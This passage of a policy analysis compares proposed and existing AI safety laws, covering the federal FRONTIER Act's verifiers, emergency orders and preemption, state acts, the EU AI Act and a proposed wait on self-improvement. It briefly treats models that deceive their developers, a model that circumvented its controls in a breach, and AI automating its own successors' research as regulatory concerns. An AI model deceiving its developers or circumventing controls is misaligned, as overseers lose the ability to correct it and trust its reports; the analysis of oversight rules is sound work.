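The greatest change would affect "very large" developers, defined as those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, including for internal use. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Verifiers would check whether a company had kept its promises, as Illinois's auditors will, and also whether those promises were adequate.

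The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether safeguards meet that standard. For example, if a model might cure a disease but might also help cause a pandemic, its benefits and risks are both large and very uncertain. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe occurs. This might persuade more organizations to become verifiers, but it would remove one reason for them to verify models carefully.

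**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". No official has this power under the state acts. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable if the Secretary made a new finding each time. The company could ask for a hearing, and a court could review a final order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison.

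The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Because a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, a Secretary could read this very broadly. A company would reply that "imminent" must limit the definition. The courts would probably have to decide, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This is the closest the bill comes to a rule on self-improvement. If the Secretary suspended model A, the company could not avoid the order by using A to write the training data for model B. But if A had only designed B's training method, and people had supplied the data, B would probably fall outside the order. The bill does not require companies to report how much of their research is done by AI,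 and it sets no threshold for automated research.

The bill is weaker than the state acts in some respects. It penalizes a developer's false statements only in transparency reports, disclosure statements and the reports that very large developers file after an outside assessment, while the state acts ban false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The bill also has no protection for whistleblowers. Its penalties, however, apply to every frontier developer, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so thirty days without a required framework could cost a developer $30 million.

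Representative Lori Trahan, whose office published a summary of the bill, proposed revisions in November. They would let states keep stronger laws, and they address models that deceive their developers and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. The state acts mostly leave out near misses. For deception, the most useful change would be to drop the catastrophic-risk condition, because developers can dispute it in almost every case.

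### The regimes side by side

The table separates existing law from proposals. It lists the Code with the AI Act, although signing the Code is voluntary.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Internal use | Deception of the developer | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois acts | Law; only California's duties have begun | Framework items and confidential summaries | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No specific duty |
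| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with full enforcement powers since August 2026 | Disputed for models that a company never releases | Not a serious incident by itself | Signatories evaluate models' ability to automate AI research |
| General federal law | Law | No specific duty | No specific duty | Only what investors must be told |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | Summaries, outside verification of the largest developers, and emergency orders | Same conditions as the states | Emergency orders can reach models trained on a suspended model's outputs |
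| Amodei's wait | Proposed | Limits one use, building the next model | Not covered by the wait | Delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor |

Amodei's wait is the only entry meant to slow self-improvement. In the earlier example, AI cut the time needed to build model B to four months, but the company needed eight months to prepare safeguards for it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would keep B from helping to build model C for two or three of the four months B lacked safeguards. B could still do other internal work meanwhile. A company might avoid the wait by building several slightly stronger models instead of one much stronger model, so legislators would have to define "much stronger" carefully.

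LawAI has proposed changes to California's act that would cover more of the items in the table without slowing research. The changes would require quarterly reports on risks from automated AI research, including any finding that a model is likely to reach a dangerous capability. Developers would also have to report when a model circumvents its controls, even if no harm follows. This duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, partly because public data do not establish that the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If it fell below the threshold, California's incident rules did not apply to it.

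### Where preemption stands

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets, which makes it hard for a state to argue that the word "new" protects duties already in force.

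Some state rules would probably survive. The clause concerns disclosures by developers, so it should not affect most of the protection that California and Illinois give to employees who report dangers. Laws that apply to businesses in general would also remain in force. California's recommendation for an emergency shutdown power is harder to classify because shutting down a model is not disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. California's plan for expanded incident reporting would clearly conflict with the bill.

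The July text could also leave a period with few enforceable rules. It does not delay preemption, but it would give developers a year to publish their frameworks and the Under Secretary 180 days to set up an incident reporting system. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states might lose their incident rules that day, while the federal system might not open until August 28. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

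The case for preemption is that one national agency could develop expertise that three state offices may lack, and companies would have one set of deadlines. Those benefits do not require barring states from doing more. Under Trahan's revisions, federal law would set a minimum, and California could still adopt stricter rules if Congress were slow to respond to the next incident. Companies would then have to follow more than one set of rules, as they do now.

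The FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revisions, an outline for a SAFE AI Act and a Senate draft are all still proposals.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considers too burdensome, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The Federal Communications Commission was told to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

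The order does not itself cancel any state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court that a state act violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It could argue that making a company publish its views on catastrophic risk is compelled speech, though that argument is weaker against confidential filings such as the internal-use summaries. No challenge to any of the three acts appears to have succeeded. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, the duties in New York's act and most of those in Illinois's will begin on January 1, 2027.
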